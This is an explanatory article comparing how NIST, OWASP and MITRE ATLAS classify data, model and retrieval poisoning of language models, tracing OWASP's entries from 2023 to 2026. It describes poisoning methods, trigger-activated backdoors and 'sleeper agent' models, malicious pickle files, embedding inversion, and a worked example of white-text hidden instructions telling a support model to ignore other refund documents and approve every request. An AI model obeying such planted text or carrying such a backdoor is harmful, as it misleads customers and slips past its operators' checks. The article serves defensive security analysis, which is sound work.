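# How NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS separate pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding poisoning

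## Where poisoned material can enter a language model

Poisoning is an attack in which someone corrupts the material an AI system learns from or looks up, so that the system behaves as the attacker wishes. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training data to make the model misbehave. In model poisoning, the attacker directly changes the model's files or its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output. Either method can produce a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

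An attacker can try to introduce poisoned material at several points. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a broad corpus, mostly text from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller datasets chosen for a particular purpose. Many organisations then connect the finished model to a collection of documents, and software retrieves the relevant ones for each query. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Three widely used security references name attacks at these points but divide poisoning differently: the adversarial machine learning report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Top 10 lists of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), and ATLAS, a knowledge base maintained by the MITRE Corporation. These documents only partly support the common account that the field has moved from one training-time category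 to a separate entry for each stage.

### One document, three entry points

Suppose an attacker writes a programming tutorial that recommends an insecure way of storing passwords, and wants a coding assistant to repeat the advice.

The tutorial might reach the assistant through pretraining. Developers scrape text from a very wide range of sources because models improve with more data. The current NIST report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to use computing power most efficiently. Nobody reads all of that text, and an attacker needs only a page that the scraper will collect, not access to the developer's machines. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker may be able to buy a few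 of the listed domains and replace their content.

During pretraining, the model predicts the tutorial one token at a time, and each prediction leads to a small change in the weights that makes the model more likely to reproduce the text. A single page among trillions of tokens will probably have no effect that an attacker can use, so a serious attacker plants many. Even then, the poison can be a small share of the training data, as Vassilev and colleagues note. The attacker controls the page, the dataset publisher controls the list of pages, and the developer decides what to keep.

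Once pretraining ends, deleting a poisoned page from the web or from the developer's copy of the corpus doesn't change the model's weights, and every application built on the model inherits them. Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived later fine-tuning, and other research in which they survived additional safety training. They cite it for cases where the attacker supplied the whole model, so it indicates how persistent a backdoor can be but is weaker evidence of what a scraped page would achieve.

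Removing the effect of poisoned data means changing the weights again. The thorough method is to retrain from scratch, or from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that predates the bad data. Another method takes less computation and adjusts the existing weights to cancel the influence of particular records. Vassilev and colleagues call both methods machine unlearning, and discuss them as a way to handle requests from people who want a company to remove their personal data. Poisoning is harder to undo because the victim, unlike someone making a privacy request, must first find the records to remove. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may be very difficult in a large corpus.

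Suppose someone copies the tutorial into a fine-tuning set as the ideal answer to a question about password storage. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, but the set is far smaller than the pretraining data, so one record makes up more of it. Poisoned material can enter fine-tuning at more than one stage. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI first had people write ideal responses for the model to imitate. People then compared alternative responses, and OpenAI used those comparisons to train a second model to predict which response a person would prefer. It then trained the language model to produce responses that the second model scored highly. An attacker who corrupts a comparison therefore affects the scoring model directly and the language model only through it.

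The original developer may control the fine-tuning data, or a company that adapts someone else's model for its own use. In practice, a crowd may share that control, since instruction tuning and training on human preferences often draw on large numbers of participants by design. The effect of poisoning lasts as long as the fine-tuned version stays in service. If the base model is clean, removing the bad records and fine-tuning the base model again repairs the damage with much less work than after pretraining poisoning.

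The third way in is through the searchable collection. For example, the tutorial might be among a company's internal documents. The RAG software splits each document into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, which it stores beside the passage. When an employee asks a question, the software embeds the question, finds the closest stored vectors and adds the matching passages to the language model's prompt. The model then reads the tutorial along with the question, and no weights change.

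Anyone who can write to an indexed location can plant a poisoned document, including employees, customers who upload files, and, if the system indexes web pages, any member of the public. Under MITRE ATLAS's definition of this attack, *RAG Poisoning*, the attacker may tailor the content so that it always surfaces for a particular query, and may include false information or hidden instructions to the model. The content has an effect only when the software retrieves it, which can happen for as long as the record stays in the collection. Replacing the language model with a clean one, which would fix poisoned weights, does not remove a poisoned record. Removing the record requires deleting the passage, its vector and any duplicates, and checking the original source so that the next indexing run does not bring it back.

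Poisoned material that enters by one route can pass into another. OWASP's *LLM03*, the 2023–24 entry on training data poisoning, describes a scenario in which an application trains its model on what users type, so a malicious prompt becomes training data. Retrieved text can also become training data. If the company keeps its assistant's answers and later fine-tunes on them, the bad password advice passes from the collection into the weights, and deleting the stored tutorial no longer removes the advice from the model.

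### Three meanings of "embedding poisoning"

"Embedding" means both the list of numbers and the step that produces it, and "embedding poisoning" can mean three different attacks. The consequences described below for the first two are inferences from how the systems work, not results of measured attacks.

- An attacker can corrupt the data that trains an embedding model. The embedding model's weights then place some texts in the wrong position, for instance by putting a chosen phrase close to unrelated questions. Every collection that uses the model inherits the fault. The owner has to retrain or replace the embedding model and then embed the whole collection again, because vectors from two different models are not comparable.
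- An attacker with write access to the database can tamper with stored vectors and leave the text alone. A passage may then surface for questions it has nothing to do with, or never surface at all. Someone who reads the documents will find nothing wrong. Recomputing the vectors from the original text exposes the change and repairs it.
- An attacker can plant documents that the system will embed and retrieve. The embedding model works as designed and the stored vectors are accurate; the text is what is bad. This is retrieval poisoning, the case of the tutorial in the company documentation.

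Only the first of the three attacks happens during training, so embedding is an odd entry in a list of training stages. OWASP put it there in 2023–24, beside pretraining and fine-tuning, and explained the embedding process as turning text into numbers "that can be used to train a language model". That describes the vectors a language model learns during training, not an index that a finished model consults. In the next edition, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* concerns RAG systems and covers how software generates, stores and retrieves vectors, so its scope is wide enough for all three attacks. A reader who sees "embedding data" in a security document therefore has to work out which system the writer meant before deciding what to inspect.

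### The older division into two phases

Before language models dominated the subject, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a NIST draft that drew on more than a dozen earlier papers, used a simpler scheme. It sorted attack techniques into two phases: training and testing, also called inference, when the finished model is in use. The training phase included poisoning and attacks that obtain the training data to build a substitute model. The testing phase included evasion, in which the attacker makes a small change to an input so that the model misclassifies it, and oracle attacks, in which the attacker sends queries and learns about the model or its data from the replies.

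NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy defines poisoning to include injecting new data, manipulating existing inputs or labels, and tampering with the learning algorithm itself. It uses the term "indirect poisoning" for cases where an attacker cannot reach the prepared dataset and has to corrupt the data before anyone processes it. The term fits a pretraining attack in which someone leaves a poisoned tutorial on the web for a scraper to find.

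Tabassi and colleagues split defences the same way in the draft. Against poisoning, they listed data sanitisation, which removes training examples that raise the error rate, and robust statistics, which limit how far bad examples can distort the model. Their defences against attacks on the finished model included adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered inputs with correct labels to the training data. They noted that the defender has to apply this defence during training, even though the attack comes later.

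The paper does not explain why two phases were enough, but a reason can be inferred from its observation that most research at the time dealt with supervised learning, typically image classification. In the simplest case, one organisation collects labelled pictures, trains a classifier once and puts it to use. "During training" then identifies one dataset, one responsible party and one remedy, which is to clean the data and train again. Dividing training further would have added terms without changing anyone's decisions.

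Some real systems kept training after release, contrary to the two-phase scheme's assumption that training is over when use begins. Vassilev and colleagues describe three early incidents in which attackers relied on these continued updates. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within 24 hours of its going online in 2016. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family so that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would misclassify it. The two-phase scheme can still classify these incidents as training attacks, since the poison worked through data the model learned from.

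Language models make the scheme even harder to apply. One organisation may pretrain a model, a second fine-tune it and a third connect it to documents, so "the training phase" no longer identifies who holds the data or who can repair the damage. Retrieval poisoning fits even less well. It leaves the model and its training data unchanged, which in 2019 would have suggested a testing-phase attack. But although it happens during use, it behaves like poisoning rather than evasion or an oracle attack, because the person asking the question is usually innocent and the corrupt material is already in place and can mislead everyone who asks.

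### What NIST, OWASP and MITRE write for

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, offers its report as voluntary guidance, meant to give machine learning and cybersecurity specialists a common language that other standards can adopt. Its categories therefore have to apply to many kinds of system, so Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by five properties: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. Control over training data and control over documents that a system reads at run time count as different capabilities, even if the attacker uses the same web page for both. NIST had already changed its scheme once, when it withdrew the 2019 draft in March 2023 in favour of a new one.

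OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes ranked awareness lists. OWASP (2026) aims the current Top 10 for LLM Applications at developers, architects, security teams and the executives responsible for security, and gives each risk an explanation, attack scenarios and mitigations. The format favours broad entries because separate places for pretraining and fine-tuning would push out two other risks. The ranking rests on both judgement and evidence. In its announcement of the 2026 list, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who calls it the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of real incidents. Prompt injection (input crafted to change a model's behaviour) still kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

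Four of the five people who wrote NIST's 2019 draft came from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, but MITRE organises its own reference, ATLAS, differently. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as a living knowledge base of what attackers do, compiled from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, the specialists who attack a system to test it. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional computer intrusions. Tactics are the attacker's goals, and techniques are the methods for reaching them. The basic unit is therefore an action, and MITRE can give one action several entries if attackers perform it in distinct steps. For example, *Poison Training Data* covers corrupting a dataset, while *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers putting the result where victims will pick it up. The number of entries has no limit. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration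 with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one collaborative project, and a move to monthly releases. Adding an entry is easier for MITRE than for OWASP, and the natural reason to add one is that attackers have started doing something different, whichever stage it affects.

### Mentioned, organising, or a separate entry

Because these documents have such different purposes, the word "fine-tuning" appearing in one is weak evidence of how it divides attacks. A more useful test has three levels. A document merely mentions a stage if it names that stage inside a category that also covers others. It uses stages to organise the text if it arranges its attacks or defences by them. It gives a stage a separate entry if a category with its own name or identifier covers poisoning at that stage and no other.

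The documents already introduced supply an example of each level. OWASP only mentions pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding, naming all three in a single definition of training data poisoning. Tabassi and colleagues organise both attacks and defences by training and testing, and pretraining and fine-tuning play no part in their taxonomy. MITRE ATLAS gives retrieval a separate entry, RAG poisoning (AML.T0070). An identifier alone does not meet the third level, though. Poison Training Data also has one (AML.T0020), but MITRE defines it as tampering with the datasets that an AI model uses, which fits a pretraining corpus and a fine-tuning set equally well.

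## OWASP's poisoning entry from 2023 to 2026

OWASP has kept training-data poisoning in a single entry since the first release of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. It has changed the entry's title once and its wording several times, and the entry has moved from third place to fifth. Because OWASP numbers its entries by rank, LLM03 in one edition and LLM05 in another can be the same risk. A second entry, Supply Chain, covers the outside datasets, models and software that developers use to build an application, and it overlaps with the poisoning entry in every edition.

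| Version | Published | Poisoning entry | Stages named in the definition | Supply Chain entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | Fine-tuning | LLM05 |
| 1.1 | 16 October 2023 | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | Pretraining, fine-tuning, embedding | LLM05 |
| 2025 | November 2024 | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | Pretraining, fine-tuning, embedding | LLM03 |
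| 2026 | 3 August 2026 | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Unconfirmed: secondary accounts do not report the definition | LLM04 |

### August 2023: "the data or fine-tuning process"

In version 1.0, OWASP (2023) defined training data poisoning as manipulating "the data or fine-tuning process" to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. This definition named fine-tuning but not pretraining or embedding. In the summary slides for that version, pretrained models appear only under Supply Chain. Embeddings appear only under Overreliance, the entry on trusting a model's output too much, where OWASP recommends them to make answers more accurate.

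The full text of the entry, available in an unofficial copy that matches the slides, has the same two-part division. OWASP advised developers to check their data sources during "both the training and fine-tuning stages". "Training" presumably means what most writers now call pretraining, but OWASP did not define either stage.

The phrase "fine-tuning process" covers more than data, since an attacker can also manipulate the process in other ways, for example by changing the training settings or the rule that scores the model's answers. OWASP dropped this wording from the full entry in version 1.1 and referred only to data there and in the 2025 edition.

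OWASP also defined the entry more broadly than the usual meaning of data poisoning, which requires an attacker. One of its examples is a model trained on data whose source and content nobody has verified. Such data may be wrong even if nobody tampered with it. In version 1.1, OWASP added a case in which a user unknowingly feeds confidential information into training and the model later reveals it to someone else. A count of "poisoning" incidents based on OWASP's entry will therefore include some accidents.

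### October 2023: three stages, each with a definition

OWASP (2023) introduced the stages in version 1.1, eleven weeks after the first release, although the 2025 edition often gets the credit. Version 1.1 redefined training data poisoning as manipulation of "pre-training data or data involved within the fine-tuning or embedding processes" and briefly defined each stage.

OWASP defined pretraining data as "the process of training a model based on a task or dataset", which confuses the data with the process and would fit any kind of training, including fine-tuning. Its definition of fine-tuning is much better. It describes further training of an already trained model on a curated dataset, which typically contains inputs and the desired outputs. This fits the ideal answers people write for a model to imitate, but it fits the comparisons used in training on human preferences less well. The definition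 of embedding refers to vectors for training a language model and has the ambiguity already described.

OWASP added in parentheses that the vulnerabilities "all have unique and sometimes shared attack vectors". The sentence suggests that this refers to the stages. If so, it is the closest the 2023 text comes to giving a reason for separating them. OWASP did not say which attack vectors apply to which stages. It called attacks on fine-tuning and embedding data the "most common" risk for developers but gave no figures.

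The examples changed along with the definition. Version 1.0 had described malicious documents aimed at a model's training data. In version 1.1, OWASP described documents aimed at pretraining data, fine-tuning data or embeddings, and named two techniques as illustrations:

- Split-view poisoning is the attack on lists of web addresses described earlier: a page changes after the dataset's maintainer has reviewed it and before a developer downloads it.
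- In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker knows roughly when someone will take a snapshot of a site that anyone can edit, such as an online encyclopedia. The attacker makes a bad edit just beforehand. Volunteers may reverse it within minutes, but the snapshot already contains it.

Both techniques exploit how people collect text from the web, so they mainly illustrate pretraining. The entry has no comparable scenario for a fine-tuning set or for embeddings, although its reading list includes a paper on poisoning models during instruction tuning.

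OWASP did not use the new wording in all of its material. The overview at the front of the same document still refers to tampering with "LLM training data", and the sources it lists (Common Crawl, WebText, OpenWebText and books) are all typical of pretraining. The summary slides for version 1.1 also keep the August definition (OWASP, 2023). This may be why the 2025 edition was credited with introducing the three stages, since someone who compared the 2023 slides with the 2025 entry would find them only in the latter. However, the full text of October 2023 already defines all three stages, and the 2023–24 entry on the OWASP website has the same definitions.

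### What the 2025 edition changed

OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition on 19 November 2024. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning much as the earlier entry did, as the manipulation of pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data. OWASP cut the explanation of each stage to a few words. It describes pretraining as "learning from general data" and fine-tuning as adapting models to specific tasks, which fixes the 2023 definition by clearly distinguishing the two stages. It describes embedding as the conversion of text into numerical vectors and doesn't mention training in that description.

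OWASP's 2025 edition explains that it names the stages because understanding them helps people find where a vulnerability may originate. But it uses them less than the 2023 edition did. The 2023 examples named pretraining, fine-tuning and embeddings, while the 2025 examples refer only to training in general. The advice to verify data also changed, from the three named stages to all stages of development. Both editions cover the three stages in a single entry and don't organize the attacks by stage.

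The larger changes were to the title and to what the entry says about models. OWASP renamed "Training Data Poisoning" to "Data and Model Poisoning" but did not define model poisoning, and the entry's definition is entirely about data. The entry doesn't say whether an attacker who edits a model's weights directly has committed "model poisoning". The closest material is a paragraph on models distributed through shared repositories and open-source platforms.

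That paragraph introduces malicious pickling. Pickle is a Python format for saving objects to a file, and developers have often used it to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which the computer follows when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction to run a command, so loading the file may compromise the victim's machine before the model is used. The weights can be sound, and the model may behave normally in every test. OWASP therefore calls this a risk "beyond data poisoning". The attack is ordinary malware stored in a model file, so cleaner training data would not prevent it.

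OWASP had listed backdoors among the results of poisoning since version 1.0, but it did not explain how they behave until 2025. It then said that a backdoor may leave a model's behaviour unchanged until a trigger appears, which makes the change hard to detect and in effect allows the model to become a "sleeper agent". A tester who does not know the trigger would struggle to find it by guessing. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a trigger may be a different length or not consist of words at all. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker uses a backdoor to bypass authentication, extract data or run hidden commands. OWASP's reading list includes Anthropic's paper *Sleeper Agents*, on deceptive behaviour that persists through safety training, which was published in January 2024, after version 1.1.

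Some of the shortening made the entry less accurate. In 2025, OWASP wrote that split-view and frontrunning poisoning exploit "model training dynamics", but both depend on when data is collected and would work with any training method. OWASP also distinguished poisoning from prompt injection less clearly. In 2023, it had described prompt injection as a route to poisoning when an application trains its model on users' input. In one 2025 scenario, an attacker biases the output by manipulating training data "or using prompt injection techniques", and OWASP does not specify that the model is trained on the input. Without that training, a prompt injection affects the conversation in which it occurs but does not change the model's weights.

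*What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, from the security software vendor Tenable, presents the 2025 entry as extending a category that had previously covered only data poisoning. This fairly describes the new title and the paragraph on shared models, but OWASP's list had already covered poisoned models under Supply Chain.

### Whether transfer learning is a fourth stage

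A Japanese translation of the entry, *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, adds transfer learning as a fourth stage after pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding. The translator explains transfer learning as reusing a pretrained model for a new task. OWASP's own page lists only the first three stages and is the better authority for the official wording.

The fourth stage probably comes from another revision of the English text rather than from the translator. The translation also recommends Dyana, a tool for analysing how third-party software behaves when it runs, and OWASP's page includes neither the stage nor the tool. In the same collection of translations, a version of OWASP's 2023 entry recommends tracking datasets with version control and keeping user-supplied information in a vector database. Neither recommendation is in the official document of October 2023, but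 both appear on OWASP's page for 2025. The translator seems to have followed drafts that OWASP was still editing between releases.

Transfer learning would have added little as a fourth stage. Fine-tuning is the usual way to reuse a pretrained language model for a new task, so an attack on transfer learning would nearly always be an attack on fine-tuning data or on the pretrained model itself. Even in the translation, the opening definition of data poisoning mentions only three kinds of data. The extra term may come from OWASP's older Machine Learning Security Top Ten, whose Transfer Learning Attack entry is listed in the translation as a related reference.

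### A downloaded model with a backdoor

Suppose a company downloads a pretrained model from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, and the model contains a backdoor. The company has never seen the training data.

In 2023, this case belonged mainly under Supply Chain. In draft 0.9, before the first full release, OWASP (2023) already gave a tampered pre-built model as one of its Supply Chain examples. Version 1.1 has a scenario that matches the company's problem almost exactly. An attacker poisons a public model that specialises in economic analysis and social research, adds a backdoor that generates misinformation, and puts the model on a marketplace where victims find and use it. The title of the other entry, Training Data Poisoning, also fit poorly with a case in which the victim did no training.

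The boundary between the two entries was less clear for data. Another Supply Chain scenario in version 1.1 has an attacker poisoning public datasets to create a backdoor in models fine-tuned on them, which also meets the wording of OWASP's definition of training data poisoning. Both entries' reading lists include PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which the company Mithril Security hid an altered model on Hugging Face to spread fake news. In both the Tay chatbot and VirusTotal incidents, outsiders corrupted a system by submitting material that it learned from, but OWASP filed Tay under Training Data Poisoning and VirusTotal under Supply Chain, with no obvious rule to explain the difference.

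In the 2025 edition, the overlap between the supply chain and poisoning entries extended to models. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* still covers third-party pretrained models that attackers may tamper with or poison. It also discusses newer fine-tuning methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. People can share these additional weights as a separate file, called an adapter, so a company might start with a clean model and acquire a backdoor by adding someone else's adapter. The poisoning entry added material on models from shared repositories and the backdoors they may contain, so the company's downloaded model now falls under both entries.

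The two entries can still be useful if Poisoning covers how the model acquired the behaviour and Supply Chain covers how the company came to trust the model. Training on corrupt messages from a company's own users is a poisoning problem that involves no supplier, while relying on an outdated, unmaintained model is a supply chain problem even if nobody has poisoned anything. The downloaded backdoor involves both failures. Where a risk register allows only one label, Supply Chain is more practical for the company that downloaded the model, because it can choose and inspect its suppliers but can't repair training that took place elsewhere. The organisation that trained the model would have reason to use the poisoning entry. This reading is an inference from the two entries and their examples.

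### The 2026 entry and "fine-tuning subversion"

OWASP's website dates the 2026 edition 3 August, while Infosecurity Magazine gives 4 August. OWASP's page for the edition has a summary of the whole document but not the text of the entries. The evidence here on the poisoning entry is therefore second-hand, chiefly from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, a company that sells application security tools. Invicti quotes OWASP's document on several subjects but gives the poisoning entry only one line. According to that line, the title is unchanged, the entry has moved from fourth to fifth, and it "absorbs fine-tuning subversion".

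The verb "absorbs" suggests that fine-tuning subversion was previously separate. It was not a published entry, since the 2025 list has nothing by that name. It may have been a candidate that OWASP merged into the existing entry during drafting. OWASP worked in a similar way on the 2023 list, when contributors wrote up 43 distinct threats and reduced them to ten over several rounds of voting. But "absorbs" could equally mean that the editors widened the existing entry's scope. Invicti does not trace the term to a proposal or give a reason for a merger, and OWASP does not mention fine-tuning in its announcement of the edition, so it remains unconfirmed that fine-tuning nearly received its own entry.

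It is also unclear what the word "subversion" adds, because the entry has covered poisoned fine-tuning data since August 2023. OWASP may have returned to the broader idea in version 1.0, which included manipulation of the fine-tuning process as well as its data. For example, someone with permission to fine-tune a company's model might deliberately train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. This attacker runs the training and doesn't need to hide poisoned data in an otherwise legitimate dataset, so "subversion" describes the case better than definitions that refer only to manipulated data. This interpretation is a guess based on a two-word label, which could also be a new name for an old risk.

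Under either reading, OWASP kept fine-tuning in the same category as pretraining, moving in the opposite direction from the common account of poisoning categories. If fine-tuning subversion was a candidate entry, OWASP declined to create an entry for one training stage. If it was only an extension of scope, OWASP expanded the shared entry.

Invicti lists the scope of Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, the separate entry on storing and retrieving embeddings, as unchanged. Under Prompt Injection, it discusses instructions planted in a RAG collection and notes that they affect every later interaction that reads from the same store. Neither point suggests that OWASP has moved retrieval poisoning to LLM05. Systems that keep learning from their users would not be new to the entry either, since in 2023 OWASP described a model training on input as it arrived.

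Invicti's summary also covers Supply Chain, which now "includes artifact-trust failure". An artifact here is a file that a development process produces or uses, such as a model, a dataset or an adapter. The phrase emphasizes the person who accepts the file without good reason to trust it. This strengthens the case for putting the company's downloaded backdoor under Supply Chain, and it is consistent with using the poisoning entry for what the attacker did to the model. A one-line summary cannot show whether OWASP has removed the 2025 overlap or only changed the emphasis.

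### Why poisoning fell from fourth to fifth

OWASP based its earlier rankings on expert judgement. The 2023 list drew on nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors. For 2026, OWASP also used data on real incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, explained the method in comments published by ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort records into categories. Of the incidents, 6,639, or about 86%, had enough detail for the classifiers to sort. Wilson said it was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

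According to Invicti, the expert vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The incident data's low weight protects the list from a single unusual year or gaps in reporting, but the data can still affect the ranking. Misinformation, which voters put near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident data, rose from ninth to seventh.

The exact formula can't be determined from the weights, but a simple weighted average of ranks does not seem to produce the published order. Prompt Injection came first in the vote and would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone, so its average would have been at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower score is better. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which finished second. If that means it placed second on both, it would have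 scored 2 and finished first. In that case, OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, such as the size of each lead, or adjusted the result by judgement. Invicti's explanation is consistent with an adjustment by judgement. It reports OWASP's view that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases, and calls this the main reason the entry kept first place.

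Data and Model Poisoning fell from fourth to fifth because Excessive Agency, which covers models with more tools, permissions or independence than they need, rose from sixth to third. That rise also moved Supply Chain from third to fourth. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the same final order. A fall of one place caused by another entry's rise is poor evidence that experts became less worried about poisoning. If the poisoning entry also expanded to cover new kinds of attack, its two ranks do not measure quite the same thing.

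Invicti does not report poisoning's separate ranks in the vote and in the incident data, which would be more informative than the final rank. The incident data likely undercounts corrupted training data more than malware in model files, although the 2025 version of the entry covers both. A successful backdoor goes unreported until someone finds it or the attacker uses it, and the owner of a model that gives subtly bad advice may never suspect poisoning. Malicious code in a model file is easier to identify and fits naturally into a vulnerability database.

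## OWASP's separate entry for vectors and embeddings

The 2025 edition kept pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding together in one poisoning entry, but it also added LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which applies to RAG applications. The 2026 edition keeps the title and ranks the entry ninth, as LLM09. Its risks include poisoned documents, so it comes closest of any entry in OWASP's list to covering poisoning at one stage only, although most of it concerns other problems.

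### Five risks, one of them poisoning

OWASP lists five risks in LLM08, which differ in kind.

| Risk in LLM08:2025 | What goes wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access and data leakage | Weak permissions let the application retrieve and reveal personal or proprietary data | Access control |
| Leaks between tenants, and conflicting sources | Groups that share a database receive each other's material; separately, sources contradict one another | Access control for the leaks, accuracy for the conflicts |
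| Embedding inversion | An attacker reconstructs text from its vectors | Confidentiality |
| Data poisoning | Bad material enters the collection and changes the output | Poisoning, although OWASP includes accidents |
| Behaviour alteration | Retrieval changes the model's manner of answering | Quality, with no attacker needed |

OWASP describes a leak between tenants, which are customers or groups that share software but should each see only their own data. One tenant's model queries a shared vector database and gets back embeddings that belong to another tenant, and these may reveal business secrets. The leak happens without anyone altering the documents, because the software searches data that the person asking has no right to see.

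Embedding inversion recovers information about a text from its vector. This is possible because an embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together, so the numbers preserve much of what the text is about. An attacker who has stolen some vectors and can use the same embedding model can embed a large number of known sentences, train a second model to predict each sentence from its numbers, and run that model on the stolen vectors. OWASP warns that inversion can recover "significant amounts of source information". A vector database is therefore sensitive even when the original documents are stored elsewhere. Inversion is a breach of confidentiality rather than a form of poisoning, because the attacker only reads the data.

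OWASP illustrates behaviour alteration with a user who feels overwhelmed by student debt. Before the developer adds retrieval, the model gives a sympathetic answer and suggests a repayment plan based on income. Afterwards, it advises the user to pay quickly and cut spending. The retrieved material may be accurate, and it's hard to call the change a security weakness.

Data poisoning is one of the five risks OWASP lists in LLM08. OWASP attributes poisoned data to insiders, prompts, data seeding and unverified providers, and the works it cites for deliberate attacks, including *How RAG Poisoning Made Llama3 Racist!*, concern RAG systems. The poisoning in LLM08 is therefore mainly retrieval poisoning.

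### Two places for embedding data

The 2025 poisoning entry, LLM04, still lists embedding data as something an attacker can manipulate. It describes embedding as converting text into vectors, which RAG software does to every passage it stores, so the definition doesn't exclude a planted document. Some of the wording does support a narrower reading, in which LLM04 covers data that trains a model and LLM08 covers documents that a finished model consults. OWASP explains in LLM04 that poisoning is an attack on integrity because it involves tampering with training data.

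The three meanings of "embedding poisoning" fit the two entries differently. Corrupting the data that trains an embedding model fits LLM04 better, because a model learns from the bad data. Tampering with stored vectors fits LLM08, which mentions storage, although stored vectors are also literally "embedding data", which LLM04 covers. A planted document fits both entries about equally well.

In LLM04, OWASP also recommends keeping user-supplied information in a vector database, so that developers can change it without retraining the model. This moves risk from LLM04 to LLM08. A false record becomes much easier to remove, but the assistant can start repeating it as soon as the software has indexed it.

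### A false refund policy

Suppose a clothing retailer's support assistant answers questions from a collection of company documents. The real policy allows refunds within 30 days with a receipt. A contractor who can upload files adds a second page, also headed "Refund policy", that gives customers a year and doesn't mention receipts.

Once the software has indexed the page, a customer asks whether she can return a coat she bought eight months ago. Her question's embedding is close to those of both policies because both are about refunds. The number of passages the software retrieves, and how closely the contractor matched customers' wording, determine which policies reach the model. If only the false page is retrieved, nothing in the retrieved text contradicts it, and the model tells her she can return the coat. If both are retrieved, the model has two conflicting policies to answer from.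 OWASP also lists that problem in LLM08, but as a conflict between sources, in the same item as leaks between tenants.

In the 2025 list, the poisoning risk in LLM08 is the closest match for this attack. LLM04 also fits by its wording, and another entry, Misinformation, describes the result. Prompt injection is a poor fit because the page makes a false statement but doesn't instruct the model to do anything. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection more broadly, as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That could include this attack, since the retailer did not intend to offer refunds for a year, but it would also include almost any misleading document. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the text contains an instruction.

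Now suppose the contractor adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the model to ignore all other refund documents and approve every request. A person who opens the page sees nothing unusual, but the software extracts the hidden line with the rest of the text. This is prompt injection, usually called indirect because the attacker never types anything into the chat.

The attack still counts as poisoning in OWASP's usage. LLM08's "Data Poisoning" scenario works the same way: a job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé, again in white text, and a RAG system that screens applications later recommends the applicant. In an LLM04 scenario, an attacker inserts misleading data "via prompt injection". The second version of the refund page could therefore reasonably fall under LLM01, LLM04 and LLM08.

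Retrieval poisoning describes how the page got into the collection, while prompt injection describes how the hidden line affects the model. A company that can record only one label could ask what would happen if someone deleted the instruction. The refund page would still mislead customers, so LLM08 fits it better. The résumé would become an ordinary job application, so prompt injection fits it better, despite OWASP's heading. The distinction also matters for detection, since a scanner that looks for hidden commands could catch the second refund page but would miss the first.

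### A component, with poisoning among its risks

LLM08 fails the test for a stage-specific entry because only one of its five risks is poisoning. A company that counts its LLM08 findings learns how many problems it has with vector databases, but those problems may not include poisoning.

LLM08 gave retrieval poisoning a recognisable place in OWASP's list. Before 2025, someone who found a planted document in a RAG collection had to file it under training data poisoning, where it fit badly, or under prompt injection, where it fit only if it contained instructions. But OWASP probably did not intend LLM08 to split poisoning by stage, since it kept embedding in LLM04. The wording on how vectors are "generated, stored, or retrieved" does read like a sequence of steps, but these are steps in handling vectors, and they also apply to theft and leaks.

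The entry is better understood as covering a part of the system. IronCore Labs, a data security company, read the new entry that way and hoped it would teach a wider audience how critical "these components" are. The flaws that OWASP cites in 2026 also fit this reading. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that runs online hacking labs, lists them as two authentication or authorisation flaws, in the vector database Milvus and the RAG software RAGFlow, both scoring 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. HackerDNA sums up the whole entry as an authorisation bug in systems with several tenants, which leaves out the poisoning but fairly describes much of the rest.

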